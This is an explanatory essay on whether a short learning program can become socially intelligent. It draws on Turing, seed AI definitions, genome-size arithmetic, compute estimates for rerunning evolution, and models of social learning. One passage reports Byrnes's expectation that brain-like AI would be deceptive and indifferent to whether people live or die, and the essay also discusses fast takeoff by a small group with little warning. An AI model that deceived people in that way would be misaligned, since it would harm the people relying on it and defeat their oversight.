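# Can a short learning program become socially intelligent, or must evolution and upbringing shape it?

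## The question and the main answers to it

Social intelligence is the ability to communicate, to work out what others believe and want, to cooperate and compete with them, and to learn from them. Humans get most of what they know through it. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and anthropology disagree about where it comes from, and therefore about how to build a machine that has it. Some expect a short learning program to learn it from experience, much as it would learn anything else. Others think that specialized mechanisms for it had to evolve first, or that it comes mostly from a long upbringing among other people. A few doubt that intelligence is a property of individuals.

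Suppose a one-year-old child is adopted by a family in a village where everyone speaks a language she has never heard, and a robot running a learning program arrives the same day. The robot doesn't know the language either. Within a few years the child will be chatting, teasing and lying in it. What the robot would need in order to do the same is an open question.

The child must at least be able to tell speech from other noise and remember which sounds went with which situations, but this isn't enough to learn what words mean. When a villager points at a goat and says a word, it could mean the animal, its colour, its horns or "go and fetch it". She has to guess what the speaker has in mind, which is an early use of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behaviour. She also has to care enough about the villagers to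 keep trying. A programmer must write each of these abilities and motives into the robot's program, or the program must learn them, which raises the question of what it would learn them from.

A program can't learn enough from approval and disapproval alone. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing machines by whether an interrogator can tell them from people, observed that a pupil with no other channel can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Each yes or no conveys at most one bit. Identifying one word among a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten answers, since 2^10 is 1,024, and learning a language requires thousands of words as well as grammar. Turing wanted other channels too. He suggested, for example, giving a machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them, but this helps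 only if the machine can follow where someone is pointing.

In a harder version of the example, the children have no speakers to learn from. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language around them create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language and with creoles. He then imagines training a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) from random starting values on data that contains no grammatical language. The model would not produce a grammar. Byrnes offers this as a suggestive example of how differently brains and language models learn, and "suggestive" is about right. The children had human brains, with whatever evolution had built into them, and they also had each other, so nearly everyone in the dispute can cite them as evidence.

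### The idea of a seed

A seed algorithm is a short program that reaches high intelligence by learning or by improving itself, with little knowledge built in. Two other possible sources of ability are evolutionary shaping and developmental shaping. Evolutionary shaping is design found by selection over many generations, biological or simulated. Developmental shaping is change within one lifetime or training history through interaction with caregivers, peers or trainers. The child in the village has had about a year of developmental shaping, after hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary shaping. A programmer could in principle give a robot either kind of shaping.

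Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play his imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years could write roughly that much if they threw nothing away. He thought "some more expeditious method" desirable. An adult mind, he reasoned, comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so he suggested programming a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

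Turing did not expect to build a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, try to teach it, see how well it learned, and then build another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

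The statistician I. J. Good (1962) also thought that training a brain-like machine would resemble training a baby, with demonstration and reinforcement at the start and conversation later. In a 1965 passage quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People who cite the passage rarely mention his views on upbringing, but Good (1966) still expected the machine's instruction to "resemble that of a child".

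Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, leaves upbringing out of the definition. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", correcting a list member who had taken it for another name for artificial life. He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* credits him with the term and adds that the program would probably start with minimal intelligence and improve through many rounds of rewriting, without human intervention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition is looser. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes a seed AI as a modest AI that can bootstrap into an impressive one by improving its own architecture.

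The word "seed" refers to two different kinds of machine. Turing's child machine improves because somebody teaches it, while Yudkowsky's seed improves by editing itself. The basic rules of operation in Turing's machine stay fixed as it learns, and he compared them to the Constitution of the United States, under which lesser rules can change. Byrnes is closer to Turing, since he expects a good enough learning algorithm to reach superhuman ability whether or not it rewrites itself.

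Whole-brain emulation does not need a seed. It is a computer simulation of a particular scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. According to the reading group's summary, engineers would scan the brain, turn the scans into a model, and run the model on sufficient hardware. If this worked, they would copy what evolution and one person's upbringing had produced, without having to know which was responsible for what.

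### Length, search and experience

People arguing about whether a short learning program can become socially intelligent often conflate three quantities that can vary separately: how short the program can be at the start, how much searching it takes to find it, and how much social experience it needs once it is running.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a program down. Search effort is the number of trials or amount of computation needed to find it, and it can be enormous even when the program is tiny. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. At 300 bits, about the length of a forty-character line of text, there are around 10^90 strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real searches use hints instead of trying every string, so the effort depends on how good the hints are. Turing's experimenter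 who can diagnose a fault has much better hints than natural selection does.

Byrnes himself needs the distinction between how simple the core of intelligence is and how long it takes to find. To explain why no one has found it if it is simple, he argues that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover, and that causal inference was a muddle for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also works against him, because a short answer won't necessarily come soon. A commenter on his post points out that a thirty-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting there took many years of research.

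The amount of computation needed to repeat evolution's search is very uncertain, regardless of how long the finished program is. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom's quick calculation puts the project out of reach for a century. A participant in the discussion below it quotes his range as 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years (one FLOPS-year is one arithmetic operation per second, kept up for a year) and estimates that $500 billion would have bought about 10^20 FLOPS-years in 2014, which is ten to twenty orders of magnitude too few. The same participant suggests shortcuts that evolution didn't have. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's parameters at once in the direction that reduces its error, might save ten orders of magnitude, and judging each candidate in an hour instead of a lifetime might save another five. Another participant objects that the original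 figure covers only the neurons. It omits the work of testing each creature for intelligence, and nobody knows which tests would select for general intelligence.

Experience is another separate issue. Byrnes thinks that fast hardware and parallel training could take a brain-like program from random starting values to adult level in a couple of weeks. Even if he is right about the training time, the program would still need something to learn from. He grants that it would learn from humans in a loose sense, as humans do from one another. Even self-taught prodigies learn from books that other people wrote, in a language they learned from other people.

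Even if someone proved that a socially intelligent learner fits into a megabyte, we still wouldn't know whether a few clever people could write the program next year or whether finding it would take a search on something like evolution's scale. We also wouldn't know whether the program, once running, would need two weeks alone with a camera, twenty years of patient carers, or the written record of a civilisation.

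### Four answers

The main positions in the dispute are these:

1. A simple core of intelligence is enough, and social abilities come with it (Byrnes).
2. Social abilities depend on machinery that evolved for the purpose (the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in different forms).
3. Culture builds the social abilities themselves, on a modest inherited base (the psychologist Cecilia Heyes).
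4. Intelligence belongs to groups, so a lone seed is the wrong thing to look for (the AI researcher François Chollet; also Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*).

Byrnes's existence proof for such a program is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain also has to fit into a rather small genome. About eight billion people share that design, and they can learn industrial design or how to pilot an unfamiliar robot without anyone first breeding a new subspecies. In his view, a program of this kind would learn to talk to people in the same way. He knows that this is a minority view, and guesses that more than 95% of those working on AI safety and governance instead expect today's language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

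An older debate about the brain underlies this question. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two hypotheses. The "universal learner" hypothesis goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture. "Evolved modularity" holds that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and that any general learning happens inside particular modules. Byrnes clearly favors the universal learner hypothesis for the cortex. Henrich and Tomasello need not accept all of evolved modularity, but both hold that evolution gave humans specifically social traits. For Henrich, these are dispositions for learning from others, such as a sense of whom to copy, which spread because accumulated culture made them advantageous. For Tomasello, they are the capacity and the wish to share goals and attention with other people.

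Heyes is closer to those two than the list suggests, because all three give a central place to cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. They disagree about where the abilities needed to acquire it come from. Heyes thinks that babies inherit a sociable temperament, a bias towards faces and voices, and powerful general-purpose learning, and that they learn imitation and mind-reading from other people. In the village, Tomasello would expect the child to be naturally ready to share attention with whoever is pointing at the goat, while Heyes would expect adults to have trained her to do it. The difference matters in practice for the robot, which would need someone to design or evolve the missing piece on Tomasello's account and someone to bring it up on Heyes's.

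Evans and colleagues deny that a single mind is the right unit of intelligence. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They find the same pattern in current AI. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, rewarded only for correct answers, begin to produce internal debates in which they check different points of view against each other, and their accuracy on hard problems depends partly on those debates. This is weaker evidence about short learning programs than it may look, because the models had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, arguments included, before the rewards began. The debating could therefore be a human habit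 that turned out to be useful. Evans and colleagues might well agree, since they describe language models as a compressed residue of human communication.

The collective view, that intelligence needs a society, also leaves some room for a short learning program, because a program that can copy itself may be able to supply that society. Byrnes, for example, imagines superintelligence as something like a million fast copies of one very able mind in constant contact.

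The answer affects how quickly AI might pass from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition called takeoff, and how many actors would share in it. Byrnes infers from the simple core he proposes that a small group could turn an unimpressive system into a superhuman one with zero to thirty person-years of work, on cheap hardware and with almost no warning. If most of the time and computation must instead go into an evolutionary search, an upbringing or a whole society of agents, outsiders have more time to notice and catch up, although whoever completes that process once can then copy the result.

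## How short could the starting program be? The argument from the genome

Byrnes doesn't say how long the program for his simple core of intelligence would be, but his argument from the human cortex in *Foom & Doom 1* implies that it can't be very long. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The design of the whole human brain fits in the genome, along with the design of the hair follicles and everything else in the body.
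2. The cortex is one learning algorithm, started from random settings, and it accounts for most of what is special about human intelligence.
3. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
4. The same brain design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can master things that nothing in its history prepared it for.

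Byrnes falls back on the first premise, that however the brain works, its recipe has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes. Someone can accept this and reject the second premise, but the case for a really short program needs both. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and if one learning rule covers all of them, the genome has to contain the rule only once. Nobody knows what the rule is, and Byrnes counts dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. He argues that the real algorithm must still be undiscovered, because a correct and complete theory would yield a simulation that could see, talk and do science, and the existing simulations are toys. One critic replied that even the right algorithm would do nothing interesting without a good training environment and others to imitate. This is a fair reply, because even a perfect simulation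 of a newborn's cortex would look like a failed theory if it had nothing to learn from.

The fourth premise is somewhat overstated. Hunter-gatherers already burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they ate, so farming was a smaller leap than it sounds, and the people who built rockets relied on several thousand years of other people's work. Still, humans didn't evolve to do orbital mechanics, and that is enough for Byrnes's argument.

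### Counting the bytes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Until recently, the reference sequence was missing about 8% of the genome. The first complete sequence added almost 200 million base pairs, according to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics and telomere-to-telomere genome*.

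Most of the sequence probably does nothing that matters. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection removes changes in about 8.2% of the genome, which is about 64 megabytes. Some other estimates of the functional share are far higher, but they count any stretch with detectable biochemical activity, whether or not losing it would affect the body.

The part that is new since the split from chimpanzees is even smaller. The consortium that published the first chimpanzee genome in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences from the human one. Roughly half must have arisen in the human lineage, and if 8.2% of those fall in the functional part, about 1.4 million remain. Recording each difference takes 28 bits for its position within the functional part and 2 bits for the new letter.

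| What the figure covers | Working | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3.1 billion × 2 bits | 775 MB |
| Functional part | 8.2% of the whole | 64 MB |
| Single-letter changes on the human side, functional part only | 1.4 million × 30 bits | 5 MB |

The last row is much less certain than the other two because it leaves out insertions, deletions and duplications. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* notes that older reference genomes also lacked detail in some of the most changeable regions, including some that hold gene families specific to one lineage. A count from 2005 therefore misses some of the likelier places to look. It also includes some letters that vary from person to person and so don't separate the species. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved* aligns eight human sequences with twelve from other apes to distinguish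 this variation from differences between species. A method that looks for long-preserved sequence can also miss a stretch that acquired its function only in humans. Without the functional filter, and with 34 bits per change, the figure rises to about 74 megabytes.

All these numbers are upper limits on the program's length. The 64 megabytes also include the instructions for building a liver and an immune system, and a good programmer could probably write the brain's share more compactly than evolution did. But an upper limit on length doesn't measure complexity. The brain's share could be one simple rule repeated 100 million times or a thousand unrelated tricks with the same byte count. The limit also isn't especially low. It is about half of the 10^9 binary digits that Turing guessed his machine would need, and his sixty programmers would take about twenty-three years to write that much.

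The 5-megabyte figure is easier to misread because it covers only the genetic changes that turned one kind of ape into another. Those changes are useless without the genome they modify, so an engineer starting from nothing would need an equivalent of that genome too.

### What fits in a small genome

Even the full 775 megabytes are far too few to list the brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare humans with the worm *C. elegans*. A complete table of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold around 200 million, so it could in principle inherit each connection individually. The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and its table would need at least 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times what the human genome holds. Because of this mismatch, which the researchers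 call the genomic bottleneck, the human genome can contain only rules for wiring.

This seems to support Byrnes, since whatever the genome can't specify must presumably be learned. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, one of the paper's authors, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a set of lecture slides, he argues that animals rely mainly on innate structure and that their learning is no better than a machine's. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he points out that most fish and insects spend little time learning from their parents, yet bees pollinate and flies dodge swatters straight out of the egg.

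Simple wiring rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can produce a grid of any size, but a grid alone doesn't give an animal a skill such as spinning a web. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a short genome could encode a skill, using two artificial neural networks. The larger one, the p-network (for phenotype), does the task. The much smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which stands in for the molecular tags on a real neuron's surface. Given the labels of two neurons, the g-network outputs the strength of the connection between them, and running it on every pair builds the whole p-network.

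Training alternates between the two. The researchers train the p-network for a while on its task, train the g-network to reproduce the connection strengths that result, and then use the g-network's imperfect copy as the p-network's new starting point. In the image experiments they repeated this 500 times. The aim is to find a genome G that makes the following quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

Here E₀ is the p-network's error before it is trained, H is the amount of information in the genome, and λ sets how much brevity matters relative to accuracy. In practice the researchers fixed the g-network's size and minimised the error.

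On handwritten digits, a g-network with 1,973 parameters built a p-network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. Without further training, the p-network read 94% of unfamiliar digits correctly, compared with about 98% for an ordinarily trained network and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept almost all its skill at 492-fold compression.

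The compressed networks sometimes did better on new problems too. The digit genome slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, but the genome from the colour pictures helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a direct copy of the full network did, with 92 times fewer parameters. In another experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as it could. Cheetahs trained from random settings often found strange solutions, such as tumbling on their heads or gliding along on their backs. Those built from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. Shuvaev and colleagues think the bottleneck discourages solutions that work only in one situation. The cheetah's genome was only 4.9 times smaller than its network, though, so this benefit appeared under mild compression.

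A few hundred-fold compression is far short of 100,000-fold. The method may scale better than that suggests, because the smallest possible g-network grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so ten billion neurons need labels of only 34 binary digits. The bigger limitation is that the researchers trained both networks by gradient descent and passed the trained connections back into the genome, a Lamarckian shortcut that real evolution doesn't have. Their results therefore show what a short genome can hold, but very little about how hard it is to find one. The researchers also didn't test the method on any social tasks.

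The experiment weakens the link between the first and second premises of Byrnes's argument. We would expect a small genome if the brain is a blank general learner, but also if it is full of particular inherited skills that compress well. At four bytes per parameter, the digit-reading genome takes about 8 kilobytes, so 64 megabytes would hold about eight thousand genomes of that size. The sense of whom to copy that Henrich describes and the wish to share attention that Tomasello describes could both fit easily.

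A cortex could start life with "random settings" and still have inherited a good deal, if the genome sets the probabilities. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) extends the bottleneck model in this way. The genome specifies a distribution of connection strengths for each pair of cell types, and each brain is a random draw from these distributions. Two brains from one genome therefore differ in their details but share whatever structure the distributions contain.

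### The machinery that reads the genome

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes the shortest possible length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two, but that constant may be large. The machine that runs the genome is a fertilised egg, which already contains the equipment for reading DNA. Chemistry folds the proteins without extra instructions from the genome, and growing nerve fibres find their way by the molecules they touch. One reader of Byrnes's essay suspects that this surrounding machinery builds whole pieces of the brain's algorithm that are not in the genes.

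This may not add much, though the amount is hard to estimate. The genome contains the instructions for most of the cell's own equipment, and yeast has similar equipment but no intelligence. An engineer would also need to imitate only the computation that the finished neurons perform, not protein folding. Still, 64 megabytes is a limit only for a program that an embryo runs, and an informed guess for one written in Python. The compression ratios of Shuvaev and colleagues need similar caution because they leave out the code that runs the g-network and the layout of the p-network, both of which people wrote.

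### A general learner with particular drives

Even if the cortex is uniform, the whole brain isn't. In Byrnes's account, the cortex and some connected regions learn nearly everything they know within a lifetime, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold drives that evolution specified. These include hunger, pain, curiosity, and social drives such as compassion and the wish for approval. The drives supply the rewards, and the learning regions learn how to get them. Byrnes expects the learning regions to be general-purpose, and the drives to be intricate and to differ between species.

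Social drives are harder to explain than hunger. A newborn's cortex has no concept of being admired, so evolution can't simply have attached a reward to that concept. Byrnes tentatively proposes that the brainstem has crude innate detectors, such as for faces and voices, whose signals gradually teach other circuits to respond when the learner thinks about other people. He considers the details unsolved.

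On this account, a general learner could acquire social skill without social motives. It could discover that people have beliefs much as it discovers that dropped cups break, because predicting people is useful for almost any goal. Caring how they feel would require a drive that somebody deliberately built in. Byrnes expects that, unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first, brain-like AI will be deceptive and indifferent to whether people live or die. Deceiving people well takes a fair amount of theory of mind, so he evidently thinks such an AI could acquire the skill without the motives.

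It is less clear that a learner with no social drive would get that far. Babies look at faces long before they could work out that faces are useful, and that looking provides training data. The child in the foreign village keeps trying partly because she wants company. If a robot had no such drive, its engineers would need to supply the data in some other way, perhaps by choosing what it watches or rewarding it for successful conversations. They could do that, but those choices would also be design work, and they wouldn't be counted in the length of the learning program.

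Another reader of the essay reverses Byrnes's emphasis, suggesting that the cortex may do roughly what today's neural networks do, building a large predictive model of the world, and that the networks mainly lack anything like the structures beneath the cortex. If so, the short general learner may already exist, and the drives still have to be written.

### What it would cost to find

A program of a few megabytes could still be very hard to find. Optimists usually argue that evolution produced one without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce one too. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both made versions of this argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two forms of it. The first is that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution.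 The second makes no assumption about method and infers from evolution's success that the problem can't be extremely hard.

To test the first argument, Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. They assume 10^19 insects with about 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second and a realistic one about 1.2 million, though more or less detailed models shift this by several powers of ten. They conclude that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to replay a billion years in one year. Their stated inputs give a lower end nearer 10^34, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 operations per second,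 so a rerun was far out of reach, as Bostrom's later book also concluded.

An engineer could skip much of evolution's work. Much of natural selection went into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection rarely favored intelligence for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But their total, like the one in Bostrom's book, covers only neurons and leaves out bodies and surroundings. This omission may matter less than usual for social intelligence, because the most important part of a social animal's surroundings is other animals, whose neurons are already counted.

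The second argument has a subtler problem, called an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how likely this is lives on a planet where it evolved. So we may learn nothing about the odds from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Philosophers disagree about how to reason about such cases.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence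 is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

SIA overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust SIA. SSA doesn't favour easy evolution in this way, so those who accept it have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

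One kind of evidence is convergent evolution. We could exist only if every step towards our intelligence happened in our own ancestry, but similar steps didn't have to happen in other lineages. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, pass on patterns of tool use and deceive one another to protect their food stores. So some ingredients of social intelligence have evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopuses and crows may use algorithms that, like those of chess programs, don't scale up to human-level intelligence. No other species has reached that level, although humans may have reached it first and occupied the niche.

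The other kind of evidence is timing. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. For them, a lock that would normally take a hundred hours and one that would normally take a million years both took about the same fraction of an hour. The time left at the end is typically about as long as each hard lock took. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so if our evolution included steps that would normally take longer than the planet lasts, those steps should be very roughly a billion years apart. Earth's history has room for only a handful of them, and at most one is likely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

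This gives some support to the point Byrnes wants his third premise to establish. Human evolution probably didn't require a series of very improbable steps. It could have required one, and language or teaching would be an obvious candidate. It could also have required any number of steps that were merely difficult, and a research team might well fail to reproduce a step that took natural selection a million years.

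In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when human-level AI would arrive, using a scale of computation estimates. The upper end, her "evolution anchor", was the total computation in all animal brains since brains appeared. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives this as 10^45 operations, though the figure usually quoted from her report is about 10^41. Shulman and Bostrom's range, converted to a total, is roughly 10^38 to 10^51, which includes both. The lower end, the "lifetime anchor", was the computation one human brain performs while growing up, or about 10^24 operations at 10^15 per second for thirty years. The lifetime figure is relevant if someone already has the right algorithm, and the evolution figure if they have to find it as evolution did. The evolution figure also assumes that searching on one planet is enough, which the selection effect puts in doubt.

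Developers had passed the lifetime anchor by 2022, when GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 operations, or roughly twenty lifetimes' worth. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who puts a lifetime nearer 3 × 10^23 operations, estimated in 2025 that one lifetime's computation cost about $200,000. If these estimates of the brain's computation are even roughly right, many companies could afford to train a human-like learner from scratch, provided they knew what program to run and had something suitable to teach it.

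Cotra's central forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to the retrospective. The main error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers learn to get the same performance from less computation. She assumed gains of around 30% a year, relying mostly on one paper about image classifiers, and said openly that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of her model. Later data from the research group Epoch put the gains at about 200% a year. The anchors weren't the source of the error, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and dropping those two barely changes the result.

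That evidence about search favours the optimists, because people have improved learning algorithms much faster than a careful forecaster expected. But they were improving programs that already worked, and they could measure whether each change helped. Byrnes expects the algorithm he has in mind to seem irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds. If he is right, the people looking for it will struggle to tell whether they are getting closer.

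## Mathematical models of how social learning and language arise

Mathematical models of social learning show that copying other people isn't always an advantage, even though it saves a learner from having to discover everything for itself. Each model starts with a few assumptions about how simple creatures live and learn, and calculates what happens over many generations. If large brains or a shared language result, those assumptions were enough to produce them in principle. But different assumptions may lead to the same result, so a model can't establish whether our ancestors took that route. The assumptions are at least as interesting as the results for anyone hoping to write a seed algorithm, since they show what such a program might need.

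### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Rogers imagined an animal called the snerdwump. Its environment is in one of two states, and it has two possible behaviours, one right for each state. The right behaviour adds b to its baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, leaving it in either state with equal probability.

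Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They investigate the environment and always find the right behaviour, but this costs them bc, so their fitness is

w_I = w + b(1 − c)

The others copy a random member of the previous generation, at no cost. That animal may have been a copier too, so the information can be old. If a fraction p of the population copies, the probability that the information is exactly t generations old is p^(t−1)(1 − p). It is worth b if nothing has disturbed the environment since then, which has probability (1 − u)^t, and is worth nothing on average otherwise. Adding this up over every possible age gives

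w_S = w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Suppose w and b are both 1, investigating costs half the benefit (c = 0.5), and u is 0.1. An individual learner then has a fitness of 1.5. The first copier has a fitness of 1.9, so copying spreads. As it spreads, the information gets older and copying becomes less valuable. The two strategies are equally good when eight-ninths of the population copies. Average fitness is then 1.5, the same as before copying appeared, which is known as Rogers's paradox. Only about 56% of snerdwumps now behave correctly, compared with 100% when they all investigated.

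Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, it must be because of something his model leaves out, and he listed some candidates. For example, snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, and they never improve what they copy or check whether it works before relying on it.

In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) modelled a critical learner, which copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, and if checking carries no fitness penalty, a population of critical learners all end up behaving correctly. What they copy is wrong only if the environment has just switched, which happens in 5% of generations because half of all disturbances leave it in the same state. Their average fitness is therefore 2 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.975, well above 1.5. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always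 beats pure copying and usually beats individual learning. Once it is common, the alternatives can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate or carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning, or the environment changes very quickly.

A general learner needs very little more to become a critical learner. According to *Rogers paradox a solution*, a guide to simulating the model, most animals that can learn individually can also learn socially, and both probably rely on the same mechanisms. This is encouraging for Byrnes, because a program that can notice when something has failed already has half of the strategy.

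Choosing whom to copy is harder. In *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two options with variable payoffs, and swapped the payoffs halfway through. Populations in which agents copied the most successful individual adapted fastest after the swap. But when the payoffs were noisy, the most successful individual was often just lucky, and copying the majority worked better in the long run. The simulation gave the copiers the information they needed, such as who was doing best. In a real village, a newcomer would have to work this out, and some people would have reasons to mislead her.

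Rogers also warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because it assumes the value of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others adopt it. That assumption is reasonable for digging up roots but not for bargaining or lying. His model is about learning from others, which is only one part of social intelligence.

### The Cultural Brain Hypothesis

Unlike snerdwumps, the animals simulated by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* can build up knowledge over generations while their brains evolve. The hypothesis, which Henrich helped to develop, is that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal gained it alone or from others. The model doesn't distinguish knowledge about finding food from knowledge about manipulating rivals.

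The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals, all with small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy. Each animal has four inherited traits: its brain size, its probability of learning socially, its probability of learning from adults other than its parent, and its ability to pick out the knowledgeable ones. Every generation then goes through four stages:

1. Birth. Groups with more knowledge per member can support more members, and knowledgeable animals are more likely to reproduce. The young inherit their parent's four traits, with occasional mutations, but none of its knowledge.
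2. Learning. A young animal either copies its parent or learns alone. How much it learns alone depends on its brain size. How much it gains by copying depends on what its parent knows and how accurately knowledge passes between them. It may then get a second chance to learn, alone or from another adult, but it can never know more than its brain can hold.
3. Migration. Each animal has a 10% chance of moving to another group, taking its knowledge with it.
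4. Selection. Animals die or survive to reproduce, depending on their brain size and knowledge.

In the last stage, an animal with brain size b and knowledge a dies with probability

d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival in that environment. An animal with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 2, filling the brain with knowledge reduces this to about 3%. Brain size therefore can't simply increase by itself. A mutant with a bigger brain than its parent can't fill the extra space by copying the parent, so at first it pays for storage it can't use.

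Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations at each setting, or five to six million years at human generation lengths, which is about the time since humans and chimpanzees split. Under most settings, the animals came to learn mainly by themselves. Under a narrow range of settings, brain size and social learning each increased the other. Good copiers gained more knowledge, which supported bigger brains and larger groups, and larger groups had more knowledge to copy. The researchers counted the result as cumulative culture if an animal with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching its group's average knowledge alone.

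The most important condition for this feedback was accurate copying. If the animals started as copiers, each transmission had to preserve about 85% of what a parent knew. If they started as solitary learners, which is more realistic, the figure was close to 100%. Solitary learning also had to be good enough to produce knowledge worth copying, but not so good that the animals had no need to copy. Knowledge had to improve survival enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a large brain. Reproduction also had to be fairly equal, as in a mostly monogamous species. When the most knowledgeable animals had far more young than the rest, populations tended to get stuck as big-brained solitary learners, without enough variation in social learning for selection to act on.

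The researchers also tried starting with animals that only copied. Since none of them knew anything, there was nothing to copy, and solitary learners quickly took over. Social learning recovered only after the solitary learners had built up some knowledge.

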